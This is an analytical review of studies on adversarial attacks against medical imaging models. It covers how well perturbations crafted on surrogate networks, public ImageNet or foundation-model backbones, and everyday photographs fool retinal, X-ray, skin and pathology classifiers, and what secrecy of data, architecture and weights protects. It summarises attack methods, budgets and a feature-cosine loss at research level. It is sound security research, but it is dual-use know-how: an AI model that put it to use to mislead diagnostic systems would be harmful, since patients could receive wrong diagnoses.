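Random noise of either size caused errors on only 2–3% of digits, about the same rate as on clean digits. With the enlarged changes, nearly every attack succeeded between networks trained on the same digits, and at most half did when the training digits differed. Sharing training images helped the attacker far more than sharing an architecture. The smallest changes show no such pattern apart from the first row, probably because they barely move a digit across the surrogate's own decision boundary.

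These networks were tiny, there was only one in each role, and no pair shared both images and architecture. But Bortsova and colleagues knew of no later study focused on the question, and every medical transfer study they found had trained the surrogate and the target on the same images.

### Other patients from the same source

Bortsova and colleagues split each development set by patient into two halves, d1 and d2. This keeps images of one person's left and right eyes, or several X-rays of the same chest, from being divided between the halves.

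In their main data experiment, the researchers started every model from random weights and trained the targets on d1. For each architecture, they trained one surrogate on d1, one on d2 and one on a random half of d2. For retinal photographs, these sets contained 39,030, 39,028 and 19,514 images. The surrogate trained on all of d2 represents an attacker who has about as many images as the hospital, but of other people. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over FGSM and PGD at ε = 0.02 and over both target architectures.

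| Architectures | Surrogate's images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same | d1 (the target's own) | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same | d2 (other patients) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same | Half of d2 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | d1 (the target's own) | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | d2 (other patients) | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
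| Different | Half of d2 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

When the surrogate and target had the same architecture, training them on different patients weakened the attacks on all three kinds of image. The drop in the target's AUC shrank from 0.42 to 0.30 on retinal photographs, from 0.27 to 0.19 on X-rays, and from 0.46 to 0.20 on lymph-node patches. The attack therefore kept about 70% of its effect on the first two and 43% on the third. That is a real reduction, but an AUC of 0.56 is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

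When the attacker's model and the target model had different architectures, using training data from different patients mattered much less, except on retinal photographs. On X-rays, an attacker with the wrong architecture did almost as well with data from different patients as with data from the same patients (0.64 against 0.65). On retinal photographs, a difference in patients alone hindered the attacker about as much as a difference in architecture alone (0.56 and 0.55). On the other two image types, the difference in architecture hindered the attacker more.

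Halving d2 changes the surrogate's training data and usually also makes the surrogate worse at the task, because it has fewer images to learn from. On retinal photographs, halving d2 raised the target's AUC by 0.19, compared with 0.12 from switching patients. An attacker with few retinal images may therefore be at a greater disadvantage than one with many images from other patients. Halving hardly mattered on X-rays, and on lymph-node patches it slightly helped the attacker. The researchers didn't include a surrogate trained on half of d1, which would have separated the effect of having fewer images from the effect of having other patients.

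They put the benefit of training the surrogate on different data at 30–40% for retinal photographs and lymph-node patches, even when the surrogate has as many training images as the target. For retinal photographs, this figure seems to depend on the surrogate trained on half of d2. The target's AUC under attack rose from 51% of its clean value to 65% with a surrogate trained on all of d2, and reached 88% only with one trained on half of it.

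### An exception in the supplement

According to Bortsova and colleagues, the benefit of different training data held for both target architectures and both attacks, but the individual results in their supplement don't fully support this. The next table gives these results for retinal photographs, with FGSM before the slash and PGD after it.

| Surrogate → target | d1 | d2 | Half of d2 |
|---|---|---|---|
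| Inception-v3 → Inception-v3 | 0.29 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.77 |
| Inception-v3 → DenseNet-121 | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| DenseNet-121 → DenseNet-121 | 0.45 / 0.53 | 0.45 / 0.51 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 → Inception-v3 | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.85 |

When both models were DenseNet-121, a surrogate trained on different patients from the target worked just as well as one trained on the same patients. Training on different patients also made the DenseNet-121 surrogate only slightly less effective against the Inception-v3 target. Nearly all of the average effect comes from the Inception-v3 surrogates, which became much less effective against both targets when trained on different patients.

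Each surrogate result comes from a single trained network, so the Inception-v3 network trained on d2 may just happen to be a poor surrogate. Repeating the training several times on each half of the data would show whether it is. Without those runs, the evidence that keeping the retinal photographs private protects a randomly initialised model is weaker than it appears from the averages.

The X-ray and lymph-node results are more consistent. When the architectures matched, switching patients raised the target's AUC in all eight comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.13 on X-rays and by 0.15 to 0.36 on lymph-node patches.

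The lymph-node results are also odd because all four figures for Inception-v3 surrogates are the same, to two decimal places, for d2 and half of d2. This could be a coincidence or a copying mistake. If it is a mistake, only the DenseNet-121 results show the effect of halving the data for lymph-node patches, and those surrogates' attacks worked better with less data, which is hard to explain.

### A hospital with a small private archive

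None of those models used ImageNet weights, although a hospital with few images is the kind of developer most likely to need them. Bortsova and colleagues therefore ran a second test, training the targets on a tenth of d1 (3,906 retinal photographs, 3,989 X-rays or 14,892 lymph-node patches) and the surrogates on all of d2. This setup resembles an attack by an outsider with a large public dataset on a model built from a small private one. The table gives the target's AUC.

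| Architectures | Starting weights of both models | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Lymph-node patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | ImageNet | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| No attack | Random | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Same | ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Same | Random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Different | ImageNet | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Different | Random | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

The retinal result is a problem for anyone who relies on keeping training data private to prevent attacks. The pre-trained model's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.13 even though the attacker had no photographs of the patients in the target's training data. PGD between two DenseNet-121 models lowered the AUC to 0.01. With a different architecture, the AUC fell only to 0.45, which is still worse than chance.

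Pre-trained networks resemble each other partly because they have learned from the same medical images, and this test removes that source of similarity. On retinal photographs, the similarities that came from ImageNet and from learning the same task were enough for a highly effective transfer attack.

The PGD results also support this. PGD usually did less damage than FGSM between randomly initialised retinal models, but more between small-data pre-trained models with the same architecture. On Inception-v3, for example, PGD lowered the AUC of the pre-trained model to 0.08 and FGSM lowered it to 0.27. This suggests the two pre-trained models stayed similar even for inputs some distance from the original image.

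The attack barely changed the AUC of the randomly initialised retinal models, which went from 0.61 to 0.60. They had little performance to lose, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a successful attack could have pushed the AUC well below 0.5. Their resistance is useless in practice, since a model that ranks the healthy eye above the diseased one in 39% of pairs isn't worth deploying.

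The lymph-node models are more informative, because the randomly initialised ones still worked well when trained on a tenth of the data. The attack lowered their AUC only from 0.81 to 0.78, while the AUC of targets trained on all of d1 fell from 0.87 to 0.67 when the surrogate was trained on d2. A small training set seems to make a randomly initialised target harder to attack, even when the target is accurate. Perhaps a model trained on fewer images relies on cruder features, which a perturbation computed on a better-trained surrogate doesn't disturb, but the experiment doesn't test this.

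For pre-trained models, the damage on X-rays and lymph-node patches was modest. The X-ray model's AUC fell by 0.11, compared with 0.47 for a pre-trained X-ray model that shared a large training set with its attacker. The smaller drop could be due to the target's training data being private or to its training set being ten times smaller.

Bortsova and colleagues never tested the most useful combination, in which a pre-trained target has learned from a large private archive and a pre-trained surrogate has learned from other patients. Many commercial products may resemble that target.

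### Images that two people collected separately

Random halves of one dataset are far more alike than the archives of two hospitals, because the halves come from the same cameras and labelling process and contain about the same share of diseased patients. No published medical study seems to have crafted attacks with one hospital's images and tested them on a model trained at another.

Outside medicine, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, came closer to the situation a real attacker faces. They had tried to attack commercial services but didn't know what to train a surrogate on, because they knew nothing about the companies' data. So for each of three simple tasks, such as telling cats from dogs, they collected one set of photographs from Google and another from Bing. They removed duplicates, checked the pictures by hand and kept 10,000 in each set. They ran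 about 13,000 tests in which surrogate and target differed in the source of their images, their architecture or the balance between the two classes.

Each kind of mismatch noticeably weakened the attacks, and a different class balance could weaken them greatly. Class balance varies between medical settings, since most eyes examined in a screening programme are healthy, while many of those examined in a specialist clinic are diseased. The data split in the 2021 experiment did not reproduce this difference, and the researchers also balanced the classes when training the retinal models. Real hospitals may therefore be better protected than the 2021 figures suggest, though we can't estimate how much better from results on cats and dogs.

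*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to software that detects faked media. It likewise treats attacks across datasets as the realistic case, because attackers rarely have data like the defender's.

### Attackers inside a federation

Federated learning is another way to study models whose developers hold different images. It lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their scans, so a dishonest participant never sees the others' scans. A server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it further on its own images. The server then averages the weights and sends them out again.

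*Exploring adversarial attacks in federated learning for medical imaging* (Darzi, Dubost and colleagues, 2023) simulated three hospitals by dividing public collections of brain scans and lymph-node patches into separate parts. Each hospital took a turn as the attacker, with 100 test images. When an altered image fooled the attacker's own model, it also changed a correct answer from the other hospitals' models in 75–91% of cases, depending on the dataset and the attack.

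These figures are weak evidence about the value of private images, because the attacker received the shared weights in every round and so had almost the same network as his victims. They do show that keeping scans private does little to protect a hospital that gives the attacker its model. Adding noise to the weights to protect patients' privacy helped only partly.

In *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning* (2023), a follow-up with the same set-up, Darzi, Dubost and colleagues also let the attacker use earlier versions of the shared model. During the last ten rounds of training, the attacker kept updating a pattern of pixel changes that would alter the current model's output, and later started the attack from it. One further step then changed 91% of predictions on lymph-node patches, compared with 61% for ordinary PGD with 20 steps. On the two brain tumour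 tasks, the new attack changed 64% and 71% of predictions, compared with 28% and 52% for PGD.

Some of that advantage may come from larger pixel changes. The 20 PGD steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by at most 0.02, while the stored pattern could move it by the full budget of 0.05. The success rate also counts every changed prediction, including wrong answers that became right, and clean accuracy on one of the tumour tasks was only 62%.

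Li, Gao and Wang (2023), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Federated Learning*, studied a participant who can't access the shared model, for instance because the software encrypts it, but still has the images he contributed. They divided the CIFAR-10 photographs among 100 participants, with 500 images each. An attacker with the images of one or two participants could train only a poor surrogate model, and about 3% of the examples that fooled it also fooled the shared model. Starting from ImageNet weights and using data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images) raised the rate to 36% with one participant's images and 48% with two. With 7 to 10 participants' images, it passed 80%.

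So an attacker doesn't need all of the target's training images, and public weights can partly make up for the missing ones. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from ImageNet and how much from augmentation. But a hospital that mixes private scans with a public dataset shouldn't assume that the private scans protect it, since an attacker can still get the public data.

Li and colleagues also report that a surrogate did worse if it trained on similar photographs that the target hadn't trained on, which agrees with the 2021 results. Attacks also transferred less well when images differed more among participants.

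Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, found a similar trend on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. Attacks tended to transfer less well the more the attacker's mix of categories differed from the victim's. Yet even when the participants' data differed, undefended models classified fewer than 1% of the altered images correctly.

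Federated training itself probably explains why the protection was so weak. Attacker and victim start every round with identical weights, so training on different images can make their models diverge only until the weights are next averaged. This is an extreme form of the starting point shared by two fine-tuned ImageNet models. Xiong and colleagues also offer a proof that transfer depends on the mix of categories, but it assumes that images within a category are alike for all participants. Under that assumption, two hospitals with equal shares of diseased patients would count as having the same data even if their scanners were completely different.

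### When a private archive protects a model

The evidence that keeping training images private protects a model is strongest when the model is randomly initialised and the attacker's surrogate doesn't match its architecture. In the 2021 experiment, such models kept 77–87% of their clean AUC when the surrogate was trained on an equally large set of images from other patients. Private images protect a pre-trained retinal model far less, at least when it has been trained on only a few thousand photographs. The small-data results for pre-trained X-ray and lymph-node models are encouraging, but they can't establish that privacy protected the models.

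Differences between real hospitals could strengthen the protection. If the attacker's surrogate was not trained on images from the camera that took the photograph, its gradients may produce a weaker attack. The 2021 experiment did not test this, because the training images for the surrogate and target and the test images all came from one source.

Keeping the training data private protects only against people who don't already have the images. A clinic that supplied scans for training and now submits claims to the finished model has some of that data.

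Developers can measure how much protection separate training data gives by fine-tuning the public weights they started from on the best public dataset for the task, crafting attacks on the resulting model, and testing those attacks on their own model with their own patients' images. Bortsova and colleagues recommend that robustness tests simulate both shared and separate data, and a company with a private archive is better placed than academic groups to test with separate data.

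## How much an attacker has to know

Keeping scans private protects a model only if an attacker needs similar scans to build an attack. In 2022, Minagi and colleagues tested whether everyday photographs are enough to attack a medical model. They suspected so, because a fine-tuned network stays close to the ImageNet network it came from, and they expected it to react to photographs in much the same way as to medical images.

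### Patterns computed from ordinary photographs

Some of their models sorted photographs of skin lesions into seven types, some sorted cross-sectional scans of the retina into four, and others labelled chest X-rays as showing pneumonia or not. All started from ImageNet weights, and the researchers fine-tuned them on 1,800 to 7,840 medical images, depending on the task.

The attack was a universal perturbation, which an attacker would normally compute from images like those the model learned from. Minagi and colleagues instead used 100,000 photographs from either ImageNet or Open Images, both public collections. They then added the resulting pattern to medical test images.

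They limited the pattern's overall size to 4% of an average image's for skin photographs and X-rays, and to 8% for retinal scans, and describe patterns of this size as almost imperceptible. These percentages don't correspond directly to the ε of the 2021 experiment. The table gives the fooling rate, the share of images for which the pattern changes the model's answer, whether or not the original answer was right.

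| Images | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | about 80% | about 70% | 30–50% |
| Retinal scans | 40–60% | 60–70% | 60–70% |
| Chest X-rays | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

All of these rates are well above those for random patterns of the same size. Patterns computed from medical images did even better, so an attacker without such images is at some disadvantage. The choice of photographs mattered less. The biggest difference that Minagi and colleagues mention is between about 60% with ImageNet and about 40% with Open Images.

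The 50% figure for chest X-rays understates the risk to patients with pneumonia. The pattern made the model label most X-rays as normal, and half of the test images were normal to begin with, so only the other half could change. A patient with pneumonia would therefore usually get the wrong answer. The pattern had this effect by accident. The X-ray models labelled about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia, so the pattern that changed the most answers on those photographs was one that pushed images towards "normal".

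An attacker with money at stake would usually want the model to give a particular answer. Minagi and colleagues also computed patterns meant to produce a chosen answer. The next table shows the percentage of images that received that answer when the pattern was computed from ImageNet photographs. The figures in brackets are for a random pattern, and they include images that would have received the chosen answer without any pattern.

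| Intended answer | Inception-v3 | ResNet50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mole | 98.8 (64.1) | 96.2 (70.2) | 86.6 (73.3) |
| Melanoma | 97.1 (14.5) | 96.0 (11.8) | 10.5 (8.8) |
| Healthy retina | 98.2 (27.6) | 99.7 (29.3) | 92.3 (26.5) |
| Abnormal new blood vessels in the retina | 99.2 (26.5) | 35.5 (26.1) | 98.3 (25.4) |
| No pneumonia | 97.6 (55.7) | 100 (54.4) | 95.7 (54.8) |
| Pneumonia | 60.0 (45.0) | 75.3 (46.1) | 72.3 (44.1) |

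Most of the attacks worked almost every time, but some did much worse. The melanoma pattern worked on two of the networks but had almost no effect on VGG16. (The paper's text attributes this failure to ResNet50, but its table shows it was VGG16.) The pattern for abnormal blood vessels mostly failed on ResNet50, and the one for pneumonia was only moderately successful on all three networks.

These networks were still vulnerable to patterns computed from medical images, which succeeded at least 97% of the time in each of these cases. For pneumonia, Minagi and colleagues blame the choice of photographs, because the models already labelled most of them as pneumonia and this left the method little to improve. They suggest that a better-balanced set might work better.

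### What random starting weights changed

Minagi and colleagues then trained Inception-v3 from random weights on the same three tasks and attacked it with patterns twice as large as before. The table gives the fooling rates for this test.

| Source of the pattern | Skin lesions | Retinal scans | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical training images | 92.7% | 74.5% | 45.9% |
| ImageNet photographs | 50.0% | 75.3% | 22.2% |
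| Random pattern | 7.3% | 9.9% | 0.4% |

Random starting weights clearly made the skin lesion and X-ray models harder to fool. The fooling rate for ImageNet patterns fell from about 80% to 50.0% on skin lesions and from about 50% to 22.2% on X-rays, even though the patterns were twice as large. On retinal scans, the model with random starting weights was fooled more often than the pre-trained one, but the larger pattern could account for that, so this result doesn't show whether random weights helped or hurt.

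Minagi and colleagues suggest that the patterns worked less well because the weights no longer resembled those learned from everyday photographs. In the X-ray results, however, starting from random weights seems to have made the model harder to fool with any universal pattern, including patterns that have nothing to do with everyday photographs. Patterns made from medical images fooled the pre-trained model almost every time, but the randomly initialised model only 45.9% of the time. Patterns made from photographs were about half as effective on both models, and fooled the randomly initialised one 22.2% of the time. Only one randomly initialised network was trained per task, so another training run might give different results.

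The study's main limitation is that every pattern was computed using the target model's own gradients. The attacker had no medical images but did have the target's weights, whereas an outsider attacking a hospital's model would be in the opposite position. Minagi and colleagues acknowledge this but think it poses few problems for attackers. Some medical models are open-source, such as COVID-Net, which detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Hospitals may also share models to avoid sharing patients' data, and an attacker might be able to estimate a model's weights because the model started from a public network.

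The first two points are true of some models, but the third needs evidence that the study doesn't provide. The study also argues that attackers will probably have access to models built for real-world use, but a clinic that can send images to a product can't necessarily read its weights. The study does establish that withholding the training images does little to protect a developer who publishes the finished model.

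### Attacks computed on the public network alone

An outsider can still download the pre-trained weights that the target model started from. Several computer vision groups have tested how well attacks work when the attacker has only those weights, but none of them used medical images.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, attacked classifiers built on public backbones trained by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. The attacker knew neither the target's task nor its training images, but had the backbone and some unrelated photographs. These were used to compute one universal pattern that moves an image's features far from their original values. The paper tested 14 ways of training the backbone. For backbones pre-trained on ImageNet, the average success rate was between 67% and 83%, depending on the training method. A visible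 patch covering 3% of the image succeeded in 91–95% of cases.

Zhou and colleagues also report that the attack still worked after they fine-tuned all the weights of one backbone. Patterns made on one backbone also worked on classifiers built on backbones that had been trained with different methods or pre-training images. All the backbones were ResNet18 networks, so this doesn't show that the attack would work if the attacker also assumed the wrong architecture.

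In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) attacked vision transformers with a change computed separately for each image. They looked for the layers of the public network whose features they could disturb most, then concentrated the attack on those. Across ten datasets and three kinds of pre-training, the fine-tuned target misclassified 93% of the altered images on average. The rate was 95% against two lighter methods of tuning, which leave the public weights fixed and train small added parts. On a network that outlines objects in photographs, the attack reduced the accuracy score from 48 to 16 out of 100.

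These figures look more alarming than they should, for two reasons. Zheng and colleagues' rates include wrong answers that the model would have given without an attack. Both groups also allowed changes of up to 10 out of 255 brightness steps, while the 2021 medical experiment allowed about 2.5 (its ε of 0.02 was on a scale from −1 to 1). In that experiment, changes to some kinds of image became visible well below 10 steps.

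Some targets were also more resistant than the averages suggest. One transformer, pre-trained with a self-supervised method called DINO, misclassified only 37% of altered photographs of house numbers after full fine-tuning, compared with 78% and 90% after the two lighter methods. House numbers look less like ImageNet photographs than most of the other test images, so fine-tuning may have moved this network further from its starting point. The same could happen with medical scans. But transformers with the other two kinds of pre-training still misclassified 84% and 90% of the house numbers, so an unfamiliar kind of image is not reliable protection.

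On four of the datasets, the attack's average success rate also fell as the model got larger, from 93% on a small transformer to 75% on a large one.

### What each detail about the target is worth

If an attacker needs only the public weights, a developer gains little by hiding anything else. Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this directly in *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*. They trained 352 models from 21 public backbones, including ResNets and transformers, and attacked each model with adversarial examples made on other models from the same backbone, which gave about 20,000 comparisons. The target models classified everyday objects in 10 or 100 categories (the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 datasets), breeds of cats and dogs, or kinds of flowers.

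The attacker always knew the backbone. The attacker's surrogate could match the target or differ from it in the images used for fine-tuning, in whether fine-tuning retrained the whole network or only the new final layers, and in the number of those layers (one or three).

Arakelyan and colleagues also tried an attack without any fine-tuned surrogate, which they call the backbone attack. It looks for a small change that turns the image's features as far as possible from their original direction:

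$$\mathcal{L}_B(x, \tilde{x}) = 1 - \cos\big(f_B(x),\, f_B(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here x is the original image, x̃ is the altered one, and f_B gives the list of features the public backbone computes from an image. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so the quantity is zero before the image is altered and grows as the direction of its features moves away from the original.

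This formula doesn't depend on the target's task. Unlike PGD in its usual form, the backbone attack needs no label. It also needs no other medical images. But the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the target outputs.

The backbone attack's success on everyday photographs may overstate what it would do to a yes-or-no diagnosis. The photographs in these tests fall into 100 categories, so an attack that moves an image's features a long way will probably push them into a different category. A model that only separates diseased from healthy eyes has one boundary, and features can move a long way without crossing it.

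According to Arakelyan and colleagues, the backbone attack was nearly as successful as white-box attacks. It did better than nearly all the attacks made with fine-tuned surrogates, and it worked however the developer had tuned the target.

They also report that the backbone attack clearly beat a strong attack that queries the target. But they allowed that attack only 10 queries per image, and they note that such methods typically use between 1,000 and 100,000. A clinic that can submit images all day might therefore do better by querying.

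Of the three details, knowing how much of the network the developer had retrained helped the attacker most. Knowing the fine-tuning images came second, and knowing the number of final layers helped least. When the developer had trained only the final layers, surrogate attacks were nearly as effective as white-box attacks. When the developer had retrained the whole network, surrogate attacks were much weaker, and anything else the attacker knew made almost no difference. Surrogate attacks also worked less well on the pets and flowers than on the more general photographs.

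Both findings are mildly encouraging for medicine, where images are specialised and developers often retrain the whole network. But Zheng and colleagues reached 93% against fully fine-tuned transformers, so retraining every weight can't be enough protection on its own. The result for the whole network also applies only to attacks from surrogates, since Arakelyan and colleagues found the backbone attack effective in both cases.

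The success rates behind these comparisons are hard to interpret because, like those of Zheng and colleagues, they include errors the target model would make without an attack. For 16 of the backbones, the average rate across attacks was 48–63% with 10 categories of object and 64–85% with 100. For the other five, which had been trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, it was 88–90% and 98–99%. A model that guessed at random would be wrong 90% and 99% of the time, so these five may have produced models that could hardly do the task even before the attack. On flowers, three of the five had exactly the same average, 24.91%, which is also hard to explain as the effect of an attack.

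### Is the backbone worth as much as everything else?

Arakelyan and colleagues go further and claim that the backbone's weights alone are as useful to an attacker as all the other information about how the developer built the target. They tested this by training two sets of models from one ResNet-50 backbone, one to serve as targets and the other as surrogates. The sets differed only in batch size, the number of images the network processes between updates of its weights. On average, the backbone attack did at least as well as attacks from these nearly identical surrogates.

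However, the surrogates came from the same backbone as the targets, so both attackers had the public weights, and one also had every other detail. The experiment shows that the extra details gave no advantage to an attacker who already had the backbone, at least with the attacks used here. It doesn't compare knowing the weights with knowing everything else.

The two attackers also used different methods, with the backbone attack changing the features and the surrogate attack raising the loss on the correct label. The backbone attack may have done well because its method transfers better, in which case the better-informed attacker could have used it too. A fairer test would apply the same method to the backbone and the surrogates.

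Nobody seems to have run the backbone attack on the public models from the 2021 medical experiment, although it would take little work. The retinal models are the obvious ones to test first, since their vulnerability seems to come largely from ImageNet. If an attack built on the original ImageNet network lowered their AUC nearly as far as one built on a fine-tuned surrogate, an attacker would need no retinal photographs except the one he wants to alter. If it failed, a private archive would help him more than the results on everyday photographs suggest.

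Adversarial examples from the backbone attack changed the target's output probabilities more, on average, than white-box examples did. A defender who records the target's outputs might be able to flag such unusual shifts, although an attacker who knew about the check could probably aim for a less extreme result.

### Working out which public model a system came from

All these attacks assume that the attacker knows which public network the target model was built from. If he doesn't, he can guess from the short list of likely candidates in medical imaging, or he may be able to find out.

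*Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (2021) describes a method for identifying the public model (the "teacher") from which a system (the "student") was built. The attacker needs a list of candidate teachers and ordinary access to the student, which may return only its most likely answer for each image. The attacker prepares pairs of images tailored to each candidate, sends them to the student, and infers the teacher from the student's answers.

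The method starts by assuming that the developer copied part of the teacher unchanged and trained only new final layers. Full fine-tuning changes the copied part and could make the teacher harder to identify. The method also can't identify a teacher that isn't on its list of candidates, so it would be less useful against a company that pre-trained its own network.

The method also requires a login to the system, which the attacker in the 2021 medical experiment didn't have. A clinic that submits insurance claims would have one, but if it sees only whether the insurer paid, it learns less than the method assumes.

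Comparing internal features is another way to learn about a network's origin. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) compared the features of many image networks using a version of CKA, the similarity score that Neyshabur and colleagues used on fine-tuned networks. In 92% of comparisons, a pair of networks from the same family scored higher than an unrelated pair. Seven ResNet-50 networks trained independently with different procedures also grouped together. The score identifies a network's general kind but not the exact model it came from. Computing it requires access to the features, so it is more useful to an auditor than to an outsider.

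Owners of language models have a similar problem when they want to know whether somebody has built a product on their model without permission. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) covers the case where the owner can see only the text that the suspected product generates. Model owners therefore have a reason to improve tests that identify the model behind a product, and an attacker could benefit from that work.

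The attacker may need to identify only the target model's architecture family, rather than its exact architecture. Bortsova and colleagues describe a 2018 comparison of 18 ImageNet classifiers by Su and colleagues, in which adversarial examples transferred almost perfectly between DenseNets of three different sizes but tended not to transfer between families. In Bortsova and colleagues' own experiments, however, attacks between two DenseNet-121 models were highly effective only for pre-trained models, and only on retinal photographs and X-rays.

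### When keeping the design secret helps

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to keep the architecture and the source of the starting weights secret. How much this helps depends on what an attacker would guess, and the study's results give a rough idea of that.

An attacker who knows nothing about a medical model would probably assume that it was pre-trained on ImageNet. If the target is a retinal model for which this is true, and the attacker also guesses the architecture correctly, the model's AUC under attack is 0.00, the same as if the developer had published both facts. If the attacker guesses the wrong architecture, the AUC is 0.24. Hiding the architecture therefore helps somewhat, but not enough to make the model usable on altered images.

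Developers gain practically nothing by hiding that they used ImageNet weights, the usual choice, but they have more to gain by hiding that they started from random weights. An attacker who has the right architecture but wrongly assumes ImageNet weights loses the advantage of a matching surrogate, which was between 0.15 and 0.19 in AUC on the three kinds of image.

This supports how Bortsova and colleagues combine their recommendations, because secrecy adds most to a design that an attacker wouldn't expect, and an unusual design protects less once its details are public. But it also means secrecy helps least in the most common case, a standard network with ImageNet weights.

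Security engineers have long objected to relying on secrecy. Kerckhoffs's principle, from cryptography, holds that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key, partly because a key is easy to replace. If a medical imaging model's starting weights become known, the developer can't change them without retraining the model and probably having regulators review it again.

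Design details can also leak. Employees change jobs, for example, and a company that grew out of a university group may have described its first model in a journal. Bortsova and colleagues say their advice applies only to systems intended for use in practice, but researchers often don't know when they publish whether their model will become a product.

An outsider can't guess or download the weights of the finished model, and in nearly all the experiments an attacker who has them does at least as well as one who doesn't. Minagi and colleagues' results give another reason to protect the weights, since someone who obtained them could attack the model without any medical images. A developer should therefore protect the final weights first. Keeping the architecture secret matters much less, and there is little reason to hide that the model started from ImageNet.

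### What developers have to disclose

Secrecy can also conflict with the law, though disclosure rules mostly concern regulators and customers. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires makers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices that contain AI, to keep technical documentation for the authorities. Where relevant, the documentation must state whether the maker used pre-trained systems from third parties and how it modified them.

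The instructions for the hospital must describe the system's accuracy and robustness and, where appropriate, its training data, but the Act doesn't specifically require them to name the source of the starting weights. The Act also calls for measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The duties for high-risk systems are among the last parts of the Act to take effect.

In draft guidance on AI-enabled devices published in January 2025, the US FDA asks companies to describe the model and its development in their applications. It also suggests that they give users a short summary, called a model card. FDA guidance is not binding, and many of the public records that Loganathan and colleagues reviewed contain little information about how the devices work.

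A company could tell regulators where its weights came from without telling the public. This would satisfy most of what Bortsova and colleagues recommend on architecture and starting weights. Their advice on data is harder to reconcile with what hospitals need. They would withhold some details that a hospital needs to judge whether a model suits its patients, such as which patients and scanners the training images came from. They would publish a description of the evaluation data, which would help the hospital but wouldn't show whether the model learned from enough patients like its own.

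Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find weaknesses. A researcher who doesn't know that a product uses ImageNet weights can't easily test whether they make it vulnerable, while an attacker loses little by assuming that the product uses them. Regulators could make up for this by asking developers for the right tests. Bortsova and colleagues recommend testing with surrogates that differ from the target in various ways, because real attackers rarely know everything about it. They also cite general guidelines by Carlini and colleagues (2019), which call for testing against attackers who have full knowledge of the system and its defences. A developer who ran both kinds of test could report how much of the model's resistance depends on secrecy.

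## Whether medical foundation models repeat the pattern

Developers increasingly start from foundation models pre-trained on medical images rather than from ImageNet weights. A pathology foundation model, for example, may learn from millions of microscope slides, mostly without labels. It then turns any small patch of tissue into a list of features, which a developer can use to train a simple classifier to recognise a tumour.

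Few hospitals have the slides or computing power to train a medical foundation model, so most will probably download one of a handful, regardless of how much accuracy it adds over ImageNet weights. Many developers also freeze the downloaded part, so its weights never change. Hospitals that freeze the same foundation model run identical networks up to the final classifier, whereas fine-tuning ImageNet weights gives each hospital a different network. An attacker who downloads the frozen model has most of the target's weights. On everyday photographs, Arakelyan and colleagues found that attacks using only the public backbone were nearly as successful as white-box attacks. Nobody seems to have counted how many hospital products contain these models.

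### One pattern against seven pathology models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, looked for a universal perturbation that would work across pathology foundation models. They trained it on UNI2-h, a public model, using 900 tissue patches from the bowel and nearby organs, with 100 from each of nine classes such as tumour, muscle and fat. At each step they adjusted the pattern to turn the features of the altered patches as far as possible from those of the originals, then reduced any value that exceeded the budget to the limit. Training took 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using all 100,000 available patches did not make the pattern more effective.

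They also hid random parts of the input from the calculation and left out the steps in which the network relates parts of the image to each other. Without these measures, the pattern did more damage to UNI2-h and less to other models, because it relied on quirks of UNI2-h.

For the test, they trained a separate linear classifier on the clean features of each of seven models. They then added the finished pattern, unchanged, to patches from 50 patients who had no images in the training set. The table lists the models for which they report exact accuracies.

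| Model | Role | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the pattern | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | Surrogate | 97.4% | 12.3% | 85.1 |
| Virchow2 | Target | 97.2% | 25.5% | 71.7 |
| Prov-GigaPath | Target | 96.4% | 48.7% | 47.7 |

Under attack, UNI2-h did hardly better than chance, since guessing among nine equally common classes would score about 11%. Its accuracy on clean patches was high, so the attack caused nearly all of these errors. Wang and colleagues chart the losses in accuracy for the other four targets, Virchow, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini, and describe them as substantial too.

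The perturbation budget was 20 of the 255 brightness steps, nearly eight times the main budget of the 2021 experiment and well above its largest. Wang and colleagues describe the altered patches as almost indistinguishable from the originals, but report no test with pathologists. In their tests, larger budgets did more damage to every model but made the pattern easier to see. A pattern as faint as those in the 2021 experiment would presumably do much less damage.

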